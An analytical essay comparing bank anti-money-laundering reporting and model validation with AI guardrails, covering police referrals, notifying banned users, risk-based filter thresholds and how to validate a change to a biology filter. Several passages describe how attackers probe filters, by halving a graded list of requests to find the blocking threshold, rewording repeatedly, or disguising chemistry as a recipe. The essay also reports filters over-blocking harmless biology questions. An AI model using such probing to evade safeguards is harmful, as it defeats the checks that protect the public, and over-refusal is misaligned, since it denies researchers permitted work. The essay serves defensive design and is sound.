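Even for abuse images, the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of offenders, and SAR totals have the same problem. OpenAI may file several reports on one user or one file, and it counts follow-up reports in the total. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* points out that a rise in reports can come from changes in a company's moderation software or reporting criteria rather than from more abuse.

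The number of reports also doesn't show whether the police can act on them. A detective can do little with an illegal image if nothing indicates who uploaded it, while a bank's SAR at least concerns a customer whose identity the bank has checked. Before a government sets up a similar channel for threats of violence, it should decide what a usable report contains. It could ask companies to combine everything about one user into a single report, state what they know about the person's identity and location, and include enough of the conversation to show the context. The clearinghouse could then publish how many users the reports concerned and how often the police identified them.

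Nobody can give feedback on each of 4.8 million SARs, but feedback on violence referrals would be much easier, as long as there are only a few hundred a quarter. An officer could tell the company in one line whether the person turned out to be dangerous, and the company could use the answers to check its criteria.

### What may a bank tell its customer?

A US bank may not disclose a suspicious activity report or anything that would reveal that one exists. The rule protects investigations, because a launderer who learns of a report can move the money or destroy records. It may also protect the bank's staff from angry customers.

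Many banks have been more secretive than this requires. On September 2, 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators issued a joint statement, which Morrison Foerster summarises. It changes no rule but makes clear that banks may discuss the facts, transactions and documents behind a report. They may ask a customer where money came from or what a payment is for, and may say that a delay, restriction or account closure may relate to suspected fraud.

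The bank could ask the restaurant owner from the earlier example why they deposited $9,000 in cash four times in a fortnight. The owner might explain that the restaurant's insurance doesn't cover more than $10,000 in cash on the premises, and show the policy. The analyst would then not need to file a report that would put the owner in a federal database. A launderer asked the same question would learn that somebody had noticed the deposits, but not whether the bank had filed a report, because banks also ask such questions for routine reasons. A false answer can even help the bank, because the analyst can check it.

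Silence does the most harm when a bank closes an account. The owner has to move wages, rent and card payments to another bank, perhaps within weeks, and may have to explain the closure to the new bank without knowing the reason. If the bank closed the account because of a pattern of deposits, an owner who doesn't know this can't correct the misunderstanding and will probably make the same kind of deposits at the next bank, whose software will flag them again.

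A bank could avoid much of this without mentioning a SAR by telling the owner that the cash deposits were the problem and allowing time to respond. The agencies' examples are mostly about fraud, where the customer is often the victim, so a cautious bank may still say nothing when it suspects the customer of laundering.

### What should a blocked or banned user be told?

An explanation helps both honest users and attackers, so a company has to ask how much it would tell each of them beyond what they can already see. When a request is blocked, an attacker learns a lot from the block itself. Suppose an attacker prepares 1,000 versions of a dangerous request, ordered from mild to explicit. By repeatedly halving the list, they can find where the filter starts blocking in about ten tries. Learning that the biology filter was responsible would save few of those tries. The same information would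 be far more useful to a biologist who had no idea what went wrong, because they would know whether to reword the question or apply for verified access.

If a company showed users a numerical score, an attacker could see whether each rewording brought the request closer to getting through, even if the filter blocked every attempt. The company should therefore tell users what kind of rule a request triggered, but not the score or the exact trigger.

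A ban harms the user more than a block does, so the case for explaining it is stronger. OpenAI lets banned users appeal, but an appeal is of little use unless the user knows roughly what the company objected to. For example, a novelist banned for a murder scene will know to send the chapter only if the notice mentions violence. Appeals also show the company some of its mistakes, but the sample is biased because many wrongly banned users will go to a competitor instead of appealing.

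Bill C-34 would give social media users stronger rights to challenge decisions than it gives chatbot users. When a platform takes down an image that it suspects shows child abuse or is an intimate picture shared without consent, the person who posted it could dispute the decision and then ask for it to be reconsidered. The bill's division on chatbots gives banned users no such procedure. It requires a contact person for complaints, but mainly for complaints that the chatbot did something harmful.

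Police referrals should be kept secret from the user, at least at first, because a user who learns of one can delete evidence or might attack sooner. Bill C-34 would forbid social media companies from mentioning a police report when they notify a user of action on flagged content, much as banks must not tell customers about suspicious activity reports. The bill's division on chatbots contains no such ban.

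Keeping the referral secret achieves little if the company bans the user on the same day. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately for serious enough violations, and a person banned for violent conversations can easily guess that somebody read them. The ban also stops the company from seeing what the user is planning, unless the user returns and the company notices, which OpenAI didn't in the Tumbler Ridge case. Police sometimes ask banks to keep a suspicious account open so that its activity stays visible. An AI company that refers a user could ask the police before closing the account, and meanwhile have the model refuse anything that might help with an attack. If the police don't answer within a day or so, the company should probably go ahead with the ban.

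The secrecy shouldn't have to last forever. If a company wrongly reports a user, the police may keep a record that the user has no way to correct. A law could require the company to tell the user after a year unless the police object. By then most urgent investigations would be over, and the user could challenge the record. Attackers would also learn from these notices, but only about the reporting standard from a year earlier, after the police had had a chance to act.

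Some worrying conversations don't call for the police. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if reviewers see signs of acute distress. In April it announced a similar feature for adults, who can name a trusted contact to be warned without the user getting a police record. These features are meant for people who may harm themselves and are less suited to threats against others. A relative may be unable to stop the user or may be the person in danger, and Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and stepbrother.

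## Has the risk-based approach reduced over-flagging, and would it do so for AI?

A risk-based approach puts more scrutiny on higher-risk customers and activities and less on lower-risk ones. Governments adopted it for banks partly to reduce useless reports, but in most countries the number of reports kept rising. The Netherlands was an exception until its prosecutors began pursuing banks, and Dutch banks now report far more than they used to. AI companies already use stricter filters for riskier subjects, and some loosen them for vetted users. This can avoid flagging many harmless requests, but only if the company knows which subjects and users are risky.

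### What a risk-based bank can stop doing

Under a fixed rule, the government decides what a bank must report, such as every cash transaction above $10,000. Under a risk-based duty, the bank decides for itself which transactions to report and which customers to watch closely. For example, it could review a retired teacher's account less often and spend the time on a company that wires money through several countries.

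Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank has 10,000 higher-risk customers, of whom 100 launder money, and 90,000 lower-risk customers, of whom 9 do. At first it uses one threshold for everyone, with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It then lowers the threshold for the higher-risk group, which raises recall to 90% and the false positive rate to 3%. It also raises the threshold for the lower-risk group, which reduces recall to 50% and the false positive rate to 0.1%.

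| | Launderers flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 87 | 999 | 8% |
| Separate thresholds | about 95 | 387 | 20% |
| Separate thresholds, but both groups are equally risky | 59 | 390 | 13% |

With separate thresholds, the bank catches more launderers and flags less than half as many innocent people as it does with a single threshold. But it flags honest customers in the higher-risk group three times as often. The last row shows what happens if the bank has misjudged its customers and launderers are equally common in both groups. The bank still has fewer false alerts, but it misses almost a third of the launderers it would have caught with a single threshold.

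### Why did Dutch reports fall while American ones rose?

*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares the United States and the Netherlands, which had both moved from fixed rules towards judgement. The United States kept its automatic cash reports and added the suspicious activity report (SAR) in 1996. Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions to a financial intelligence unit, which decides which ones are suspicious and passes those to investigators. From 2005, a new list of what firms had to report still included some fixed amounts, but also covered any transaction that a firm had reason to link to money laundering or terrorist financing.

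Dutch reports, excluding those on money transfers, fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. US banks' suspicious activity reports rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. The Dutch reports also seemed to be of good quality, since the country's financial intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' reports suspicious in 2007. Dutch convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007, while the American conviction rate declined.

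The Dutch figures don't clearly show that the risk-based approach worked. Including money transfers, which made up 88% of reports in 2007, the total rose that year from 172,873 to 214,040. Unger and van Waarden had a fair reason to exclude transfers, because two large transfer companies had just come under the reporting duty. But the Netherlands also raised a fixed limit for banks from €10,000 to €15,000 in 2005, which would have reduced reports even if nobody's judgement had improved. And money laundering only became a separate crime in Dutch law in 2001, so convictions may have risen because prosecutors were getting used to the new offence.

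Unger and van Waarden attributed the difference between the countries to how each treated firms that failed to report. In the years after 2001, US authorities fined four banks between $24 million and $80 million each. The Dutch maximum was €150,000, and three-quarters of the cases that reached prosecutors ended in fines of between €175 and €11,250. Dutch officials also drew up the new list with the industries that had to use it. American firms face more lawsuits and harsher penalties in general, so they have learned to be cautious. Unger and van Waarden therefore doubted that the United States could easily follow Takáts's recommendation to lower its fines.

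The explanation is plausible, but comparing two countries can't prove it because they differ in too many other ways. A better test would be to make Dutch enforcement much tougher and see whether reports rose. The Netherlands has since done something close to this.

### What happened when the Netherlands got tougher

Several Dutch banks agreed to large settlements with prosecutors in 2018 and 2021, and the central bank put banks with weak controls through long repair programmes. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Executive summary* (2026), banks' reports then rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024. The table combines Unger and van Waarden's figures for 2007 with later figures from FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026), the intelligence unit's own account of its work.

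| Year | Transactions banks reported | Bank transactions declared suspicious | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5,900 | 2,848 | 48% |
| 2023 | 672,085 | 122,744 | 18% |
| 2024 | 534,103 | 65,391 | 12% |
| 2025 | 630,461 | 58,013 | 9% |

In 2007, excluding money transfers, the Dutch filed fewer reports per inhabitant than American banks. By 2024, Dutch banks alone filed about four times as many per inhabitant as US banks and credit unions.

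Some of this growth comes from how banks count reports. One bank may combine 100 payments between the same two accounts into a single report, while another files 100, and banks increasingly report fraud one transaction at a time. Limited staff also partly explains the falling share in the last column. The intelligence unit had the equivalent of 128.5 full-time employees in 2025 and received over 3 million reports from all sources, so it would pick out a smaller share even if the reports were as good as before. Still, the timing fits Unger and van Waarden's explanation, because Dutch banks reported sparingly while a missed case cost them little and stopped doing so once missed cases became expensive.

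The central bank told credit card companies to report every form of fraud, including past cases, and their reports rose from 10,771 in 2023 to 421,189 in 2024. The unit declared 1,659 of their transactions suspicious in 2024, up from 1,027 in 2023. It may not have finished with the new reports, but so far a 39-fold increase in reports has led to only about 1.6 times as many transactions being declared suspicious.

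Judgement does seem to produce better reports than fixed thresholds, even if it hasn't kept their number down. Fixed thresholds accounted for 60% of the reports the Dutch unit received in 2025 but only about 13% of those it declared suspicious. The unit declared about 1 in 150 threshold reports suspicious, compared with 1 in 15 of those based on a firm's suspicion. The true difference in quality is probably smaller than tenfold, because a report based on suspicion comes with an explanation that gives analysts somewhere to start, and many threshold reports concern foreign payments that only pass through a Dutch company.

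The Court of Audit concluded that Dutch checks were still not risk-based. The central bank had announced in 2022 that they should be, but the auditors found little change up to 2024. They partly blame the repair programmes, which led banks to check rigorously regardless of risk. A bank under such a programme can easily prove that it checked everybody, but it would have to defend every decision to check somebody less.

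The checks may also have fallen on the wrong people, and nobody could show that they fell on the right ones. In its announcement of the audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2026) reported that banks questioned mosques about their transactions even when no cash or foreign transfers were involved. The Catholic and Protestant churches it interviewed had no such trouble, and neither did most restaurants, bars and hotels, although that sector is a recognised laundering risk. Of the bank reports the auditors examined, 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames. The auditors could not explain this and called it a possible sign of discrimination. Dutch banks spent about €1.6 billion on compliance in 2024, up from €1.16 billion in 2021, but nobody had measured whether the extra checks prevented any laundering.

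### Did Italian banks lower the bar?

Italy introduced its risk-based approach in 2009. To find out what banks did with their new discretion, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, first built a model of how a reporting threshold affects crime. In the model, a bank weighs the evidence about each customer and reports anyone above the threshold. A person launders money if

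gain > S × (R₁ − R₀),

where S is the expected penalty after a report, R₁ is the probability that the bank reports a launderer, and R₀ is the probability that it reports an innocent customer. R₀ matters because an honest person risks a report too. If the bank reported everybody, honesty would offer no protection and the reports would deter nobody.

Deterrence is strongest at the threshold where the gap between R₁ and R₀ is widest. But when laundering is fairly rare, a somewhat higher threshold leads to fewer mistakes, because most customers are innocent. In the example below, the evidence scores follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for launderers and −1 for innocent customers. Possible gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and S is 1.4.

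| Threshold | Launderers reported | Innocent customers reported | Customers who launder | Customers the bank gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 50% | 33% | 34% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 13% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 33% | 18% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 reduces the bank's mistakes from 16% of customers to 10%, but nearly triples the share who launder money. A regulator therefore can't minimize mistakes and maximize deterrence at the same time. This result depends on the strong assumption that a report harms an innocent customer as much as a launderer. Most innocent customers never hear about the report. If it didn't harm them at all, a lower threshold would always deter more laundering.

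The researchers then used data from Italian provinces for 2009 to 2012. They couldn't observe the banks' thresholds, so they estimated them from the number of reports relative to crimes that generate dirty money, such as fraud and drug trafficking, taking more reports per crime to mean a lower threshold. By this measure the threshold fell every year, while police reports of laundering stayed roughly level relative to banking activity. The researchers concluded that banks had moved close to the best threshold for deterrence at the expense of accuracy, and were probably raising too many false alarms.

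The evidence for more false alarms is mixed. The Italian authority dismissed 7.5% of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008, 20.7% in 2009 and 13.1% in 2010, but only 4.0% in 2011 and 5.4% in 2012. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues credit the later fall to a new computer system at the authority. A faster system would clear a backlog, but it is less clear why it would lead analysts to dismiss a smaller share of reports. Banks may instead have needed two years to learn the new duty. That would also fit the study of Italian inspections in 2012 and 2013, in which the extra reports were about as good as the old ones.

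The statistics have problems too. The threshold estimate is calculated from the number of reports, so it is almost bound to fall when reports rise. According to the article's text, laundering was lower where thresholds were higher, but its results table shows the opposite. By the study's own reasoning, the table's result would mean that banks' thresholds were above the best level for deterrence, though perhaps only slightly. The researchers also had no data on missed launderers and inferred from the model that there were fewer of them. The study is better evidence of early difficulties in Italy than of lasting over-reporting.

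### What US regulators have changed and what they have proposed

In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators published answers to common questions about SARs. They confirmed that banks don't have to document a decision not to file, and that cash transactions near $10,000 don't automatically require a SAR. The first answer removes one reason to file defensively, although cautious banks may keep documenting these decisions in case an examiner reopens the alert. FinCEN's total of 4.8 million SARs covers the year that ended in September 2025, before the answers were published, so it can't show whether they made a difference.

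The larger changes are still proposals.

| Measure | Date | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on SARs | October 2025 | Published; they explain existing duties |
| FinCEN's rule on compliance programmes, with matching rules from three bank regulators | April 7, 2026 | Proposed |
| The Federal Reserve's matching rule | July 7, 2026 | Proposed |
| FinCEN's rule on customer checks | November 17, 2026 | Proposed, open for comment |

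No final rule on compliance programmes seems to exist yet. Morrison Foerster still described the programme rules as proposals in late October. FinCEN wants to give banks 12 months to prepare once its rule is final, so they probably won't have to comply before December 2027. Until the final rule takes effect, banks also don't have to build the government's list of national priorities into their programmes (FinCEN, 2026).

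According to Morrison Foerster, the April proposal separates the design of a bank's programme from how the bank carries it out. A bank would have to assess its risks, test its programme independently, train its staff and appoint a compliance officer based in the United States. If it has done this properly, regulators could take major action over how it runs the programme only for "significant or systemic" failures, and only after consulting FinCEN. They could still act against a bank that never set up a proper programme, and the proposal would not affect criminal prosecutors. The Federal Reserve's version would also emphasise systemic flaws over isolated ones, according to *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation* (Campbell, 2026).

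FinCEN argues that banks now spend too much effort on meeting formal requirements, and that the change would give investigators more useful information about the most serious threats. Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, made a similar case for the November proposal, saying that banks would be more effective with greater freedom to concentrate on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026). The history of defensive filing partly supports both arguments. If an isolated miss no longer led to punishment, a bank would have less reason to file a weak report to protect itself.

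One objection is that a systemic failure often looks isolated at first. An examiner who found a single alert that U.S. Bank had suppressed could not have known there were thousands more. If regulators have to establish a pattern before they act, launderers will have longer to use the bank. Regulators could answer that examiners would still be free to investigate, and that the failures at U.S. Bank and TD Bank were large enough to count as systemic under almost any definition.

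The proposals might also change too little. Formal action is already rare, and if examiners keep making smaller criticisms, banks will keep filing to avoid them. The Dutch central bank's 2022 announcement had little effect on what banks did. Unger and van Waarden predicted that vague duties would become detailed rules as firms demanded certainty and courts supplied it, and that this would happen sooner in the United States. They point to American food safety, where a system meant to focus on a few critical hazards grew into 123 pages of procedures.

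### Would higher dollar limits do the job?

A simpler way to get fewer reports is to raise the amounts that trigger them. Some industry associations told GAO that they supported higher amounts because compliance would cost less. Law enforcement agencies generally worried that the change would lose them financial intelligence and harm their investigations.

The police have a point, because a dollar limit removes reports by size, not by how suspicious they are. In the Netherlands, 66% of the completed transactions that the intelligence unit declared suspicious in 2025 were below €10,000, though they accounted for only about 1% of the money. A higher limit would do little harm to tracing large sums, but it could miss many people who pay for smuggling or exploitation in small amounts. The Dutch figures overstate the effect for the United States, where a bank adds up related transactions before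 applying the $5,000 minimum for SARs.

FinCEN estimates that doubling the dollar limits for reporting would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018 but SARs by only 21%. A 21% cut from today's 4.8 million SARs would leave about 3.8 million, still a million more than in 2019. AI guardrails have no good equivalent of a dollar amount, since a short question can be as dangerous as a long one.

### Stricter filters for riskier subjects

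AI companies already vary their thresholds by subject. At launch, Claude Fable 5's filters blocked most exam questions in biology and related subjects but none in mathematics or philosophy. This was hard on biologists but much better than filtering every subject as strictly. If 1% of requests concern dangerous subjects, a filter that blocks 5% of all requests blocks 100 times as many as one that blocks 5% of the requests on dangerous subjects.

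A subject is only a rough guide to risk, however. Fable 5 blocked even high-school biology questions. A money transfer company in the Netherlands classed two more countries as high-risk and then had to report every transaction connected with them. The concern about risk was reasonable in both cases, but the category was too broad to be useful. Anthropic's August revision of the biology filter did better because it drew finer distinctions within the subject.

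Looser checks also encourage people to exploit them by appearing low-risk. A launderer who learns that banks rarely look at retired teachers will try to recruit some, and an attacker who finds that a filter rarely blocks cooking questions will describe a chemistry problem as a recipe. AI companies should therefore keep reviewing a random sample of requests on subjects they consider safe. If reviewers find disguised chemistry, the company can change its filter before the trick becomes common.

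### Who gets the looser filter?

Anthropic also varies its filters by user. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos, the version of Fable with looser filters. OpenAI applies the same principle in its trusted-access schemes.

The numbers support this if vetted users are less likely to do harm. The guardrail in the earlier example refused about 105 harmless requests for every harmful one it stopped. If vetted scientists sent harmful requests a tenth as often, that ratio would rise to about 1,050 to one for them. Each of those refusals would probably also do more damage, because it would interrupt somebody's work.

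The argument weakens if a vetted user with bad intentions can do more damage. Someone with a laboratory and years of training can use a dangerous answer that would be useless to most people. If harmful requests are a tenth as common among vetted users but each is ten times as dangerous, the average risk per request is the same as for other users. Somebody could also steal a vetted user's login. The company can limit both risks by loosening only the filter that interferes with the user's work. For example, a cancer laboratory needs to ask about viruses but not about breaking into computers.

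The pharmacology student who asked about snake venom would probably stay under the strict filter. So might an independent security researcher, a two-person start-up or a hospital in a country whose records the company can't check. They aren't necessarily riskier than an employee of a large drug company, but they cost more to vet. A $500 check works out to 50 cents per user for a company with 1,000 users, but the full $500 for the student. Banks have turned away money transmitters for a similar reason. The student is better off than a rejected bank customer, though, because Anthropic still provides the model and sends blocked requests to a weaker one.

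Universities could reduce this unfairness by vouching for their students and staff. They already know who these people are and what they study, so the AI company would only have to vet the university. The company would need to withdraw access from a university that vouched carelessly, because otherwise vouching would soon mean little.

### Can a company judge a user's risk as a bank does?

A bank has checked its customer's identity, asked what the account is for and perhaps seen years of wages and rent go through it. An AI company may have only an email address, a payment card and some conversations. Those conversations can reveal more about someone's intentions than a bank statement would, but they are easier to fake. An attacker can make an account look like a student's by asking innocent biology questions for a month, whereas building a false history at a bank takes money and, usually,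 somebody's real identity.

Many people also reach a model through another company's app. The AI company can vet the firm that made a tutoring app but may know nothing about the pupils who use it. Banks have the same problem with money transmitters, whose customers they never meet. An AI company could set the filter according to the app's purpose, so that a tutoring app can discuss school biology freely but can't get detailed laboratory instructions, whoever is asking.

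The Dutch experience is a warning against using a person's name, nationality or religion as a shortcut for judging risk. An AI company might do this unintentionally, for example if its classifier was trained on few harmless examples in Arabic and rates Arabic questions about disease as more suspicious. The company could check by sending the same harmless requests in different languages, and from test accounts that differ only in name or country, and comparing how often the filter blocks them.

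The company should also check whether vetted users are safer, which Dutch banks and their supervisors never established for the groups they singled out. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to examine 3 million requests from vetted users without finding a harmful one to show that fewer than 1 in a million are harmful. The company could keep the strict filter running silently on these accounts and have staff read only what it flags. If it flagged 0.1%, staff would read about 3,000 of the 3 million requests. They would still miss any harmful requests the filter didn't flag, so their count would be a minimum.

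Even accurate risk ratings won't reduce over-blocking if a company expects one mistake to ruin it. Courts or a future AI regulator could borrow the American idea of reserving severe penalties for significant or systemic failures. A company that had tested its filter properly would then have less reason to refuse medical questions for fear of a single bad answer. The idea works much less well for weapons. Regulators can judge a bank by its overall record because missing one suspicious deposit is rarely a disaster, but one failure of a biology filter could kill thousands of people. No regulator is likely to excuse that as isolated, so companies will have a strong reason to keep over-blocking biology however the rules for ordinary harms change.

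## Do bank model validation rules carry over to guardrails?

Before an AI company loosens a filter, someone who didn't build it should check that the change is safe. Banks call this independent check model validation, and it covers whether a model is soundly built, performs as intended and keeps doing so. US regulators explained in 2011 how banks should do it, and most of their method would suit a guardrail. It works least well for filters against weapons, because these change every few weeks and catch so few real attackers that there is little to compare their scores with.

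In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a looser version that leaves out generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). An AI company would do best to combine the old guidance's checks with the new version's flexible timing.

### What regulators asked for in 2011

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the 2011 guidance, usually called SR 11-7, when banks were relying on more and more models. A bank might use one to estimate how many borrowers will default and another to estimate its losses in a market crash. If an estimate is wrong, the bank may not find out until it has lost money.

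Under SR 11-7, a bank kept an inventory of its models. People other than the developers examined each model's design, including its data and assumptions, and compared its outputs with what later happened. For example, if the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 should have defaulted. The bank then kept monitoring the model, because customers and markets change.

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, adds that banks had to review each model at least once a year. The regulators also suggested tying validators' pay to how critical and unbiased their reviews were. They wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts independent enough to be frank and senior enough to get the model changed. U.S. Bank shows why seniority matters. Its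 staff had good evidence that the alert thresholds were too high, but they couldn't hire the investigators that lower thresholds would require.

### Did validation slow down useful changes?

In 2021 the regulators issued a statement on how the guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems. Whether a system counted as a model depended on the bank, but a simple stand-alone tool that flagged transactions on a single factor did not count. A rule that flags cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000 would therefore probably not have been subject to validation, but software that scores how unusual a payment is for a customer probably would have been.

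Banks complained that validation made these systems hard to improve. A team proposing a better rule had to document it, test it on old transactions and wait for a validator, while launderers could change their methods quickly. Regulators called the guidance nonbinding in 2021, but the 2011 text had tied parts of it to "supervisory expectations", so a cautious bank could not be sure that an examiner would accept a shortcut.

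Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on how soon the bank would notice a bad change without validation. Let *g* be the number of extra launderers the bank expects the change to catch each month, and *d* the number of months validation takes. Let *p* be the chance that the change has a fault that a validator would find, L the number of launderers the fault would let through each month, and *t* the number of months before the bank noticed it anyway. Validating first is better when

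*p* × L × *t* > *g* × *d*.

Suppose a change should catch 5 more launderers a month, validation takes four months, and there is a 10% chance that the change has a fault that would let 30 through each month. The bank would miss 20 launderers by waiting for validation. If it would notice the fault within two months, it would miss only 6 on average by not waiting, so it should make the change now and validate it while it runs. If noticing would take a year, it would miss 36 on average, so it should validate first. Some banks are very slow to notice faults; TD Bank left one rule switched off for 11 years.

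### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew the 2011 guidance and the 2021 statement. The Federal Reserve calls their replacement SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

| | Before | Since April 17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Almost any quantitative method that produces an estimate | Only complex methods; fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them don't count |
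| Which banks it concerns | Banks of any size, though the FDIC mostly exempted those under $1 billion | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Models bought from a vendor | Get evidence of how the vendor built the model, validate it independently and plan for disruptions | Understand the model and monitor its results |
| If a bank ignores the guidance | Unclear | No criticism for that alone |

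Under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks should put the most effort into their most important models. A model's importance depends on its purpose and on how much of the business relies on it. A bank may only need to list an unimportant model and watch for changes. Models that help a bank meet legal requirements generally rank as riskier, so a large bank would probably still put a statistical money-laundering model near the top.

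The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes the 2011 guidance as a defence against bad models and the new guidance as recognising "the risk of not using models". That largely accepts the banks' complaint. But TD Bank and U.S. Bank both neglected testing to save money, and a manager who wants to do the same now has one less objection to overcome. It is too early to tell whether banks are validating less.

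Regulators can still punish a bank if poor model management leads it to break the law or engage in an unsafe practice. They also continue to enforce money-laundering rules. In October the regulator imposed a $750 million assessment on Bank of America for deficient anti-money-laundering compliance, according to the OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026).

### Where generative AI was left

The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) as too "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Nearly eight months later, the request does not seem to have appeared. It isn't in the OCC's news releases up to December 4 or its *2026 Bulletins* (2026) up to December 2, and a joint request would normally be in both.

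Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers must work out on their own how to control agentic AI. The umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has since published questions that examiners may ask, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In November the OCC (2026) gave its own examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The framework creates no new duties for banks.

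The OCC's main principle is that controls should get stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. The principle carries over well to guardrails. A one-line keyword filter on questions about viruses deserves more scrutiny than a sophisticated classifier for rude jokes.

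None of this guidance binds AI companies, but it could cover a guardrail at a bank. Suppose a large bank puts a filter in front of its generative customer chatbot. SR 26-2 does not apply to the chatbot, because it is generative, but a filter that only produces a score fits the definition of a model much better, because it turns data into a "quantitative estimate". The bank might then have reason to validate the filter under SR 26-2. A filter made from a language model, like Anthropic's 2025 design, is harder to classify.

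### New York wants a signature

New York has its own binding rule, Part 504 of the state's banking regulations. Since 2017, it has applied to state-licensed banks, branches of foreign banks, money transmitters and check cashers. These firms must test a monitoring system and its input data before and after introducing the system. They must also document the assumptions and thresholds behind the system's rules and keep checking that these still make sense. By April 15 each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the system complies.

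The state's Department of Financial Services proposed a tougher rule in 2015. It would have banned firms from changing a system because they lacked the staff to review its alerts, which is roughly what U.S. Bank did. It also warned of criminal penalties for officers who signed a false certificate. The department dropped both provisions from the final rule, which instead requires firms to document serious weaknesses and their plans to fix them.

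Part 504's data tests would be worth copying. A test that followed transfers from the source to the alert could have found the transfers that UBS's software missed, and planted requests can similarly show what a guardrail misses.

An officer who has to sign the certificate will ask harder questions, but has more to fear from a missed crime than from many needless alerts. An AI executive in the same position would probably want a stricter filter than users need. A better certificate would state that the company has measured both what the filter misses and what it wrongly blocks.

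### Validating one change to a biology filter

Suppose an AI company's biology filter gives each request a score from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.5. After complaints from researchers, the filter team wants to raise the threshold to 0.7. In a typical week, 100,000 requests score above 0.5, and 40,000 of those score below 0.7. These figures are invented. A validator following the banks' method could ask the following questions.

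| Check | What the validator asks | Data that would answer it | What would trigger a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which products and models use this threshold? | A list of every route a request can take | A new app, file type or model |
| Design | Do higher scores mean more dangerous requests? | Experts' ratings of requests, made without seeing the scores | New training data or new written rules |
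| Outcomes | How many dangerous requests would now get through? | A sample scoring 0.5 to 0.7, and planted test requests | A real case of misuse, or a new kind of attack |
| Monitoring | Do blocks fall by 40%, as expected? | A trial on 5% of users | Blocks falling by less than 30% or more than 50% |
| Independent challenge | Who can stop the change? | A written decision, including any objections | A manager overruling the validator |

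The validator should first check whether raising the threshold would help the people who complained. If 150 of 200 complaints concern requests that scored above 0.7, raising the threshold to 0.7 would still leave three-quarters of the 200 requests blocked. In that case, the filter is scoring certain kinds of harmless biology too high, and retraining it on better examples would help more.

To check the design, biologists could rate each answer from 1 to 5 for how useful it would be to somebody making a weapon. Clear attempts to make a weapon are too rare to count, but the validator can learn something from ratings of ordinary requests. If requests that score 0.55 get the same average rating as those that score 0.75, the score does not separate mild requests from worrying ones in that range, and the threshold is arbitrary.

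Outcomes are the hardest to check. A bank can wait a year and see which borrowers default, but an AI company rarely learns what anyone did with an answer. The nearest substitute is to have experts judge the requests. Suppose they read 3,000 requests that scored between 0.5 and 0.7 and find nothing dangerous. By the rule of three, up to 1 in 1,000 requests in that range could still be dangerous, which would be 40 a week.

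That is far too many if a missed request is very costly. If a mistaken block costs $5 and a miss costs $1 million, then under the earlier cost formula the company can release these requests only if fewer than about 1 in 200,000 are dangerous. To show that the rate is that low, experts would have to read 600,000 requests, which is every request in the range for 15 weeks. A sample of 3,000 can't show that the change is safe, though finding even one dangerous request in it would give the validator a reason to reject the change.

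The validator learns more from planted requests. Suppose staff and outside biologists write 1,000 dangerous requests, and the filter catches 960 at the old threshold and 930 at the new one. Recall falls only from 96% to 93%, but misses rise from 40 to 70. The difference matters more against somebody who keeps trying. If each rewording has an independent chance of getting through, an attacker has a 50% chance of success after about 17 attempts at the old threshold and about 10 at the new one. The company might still accept the new threshold if it reliably bans people after five blocked attempts.

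The validator should also check what happens to the 30 requests that the filter no longer catches. If the model itself refuses 25 of them, the change produces five dangerous answers instead of 30. But the company shouldn't assume the model will catch what the filter misses. SR 26-2 warns banks that models that share data or assumptions can fail together. A filter and a model trained on similar examples may both accept the same disguised request.

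The validator reports how much risk the change adds and how certain that estimate is. Senior managers then have to decide whether sparing researchers up to 40,000 blocks a week is worth the added risk, because the filter team would be judging its own work if it decided alone.

### What happens when attackers adapt?

Launderers and people who attack chatbots may keep studying a system and changing their behaviour to beat it, more than borrowers do with a bank's credit model, so a test on last year's cases is a less reliable guide to next year's. The planted requests also become less useful over time. If developers train the filter on the same 1,000 requests that the validator uses, it will soon catch nearly all of them, even if it is no better at stopping new attacks.

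The validator should therefore keep a set of test requests that the developers never see, and replace some of them before each major review. It would also help to hire new attackers for each review and record how long they take to beat the filter. If skilled testers needed 40 hours to beat the old filter and need 10 to beat the new one, the difference suggests a weakness that a recall figure might not show. The comparison is fair only if both groups are about equally skilled and know the same tricks.

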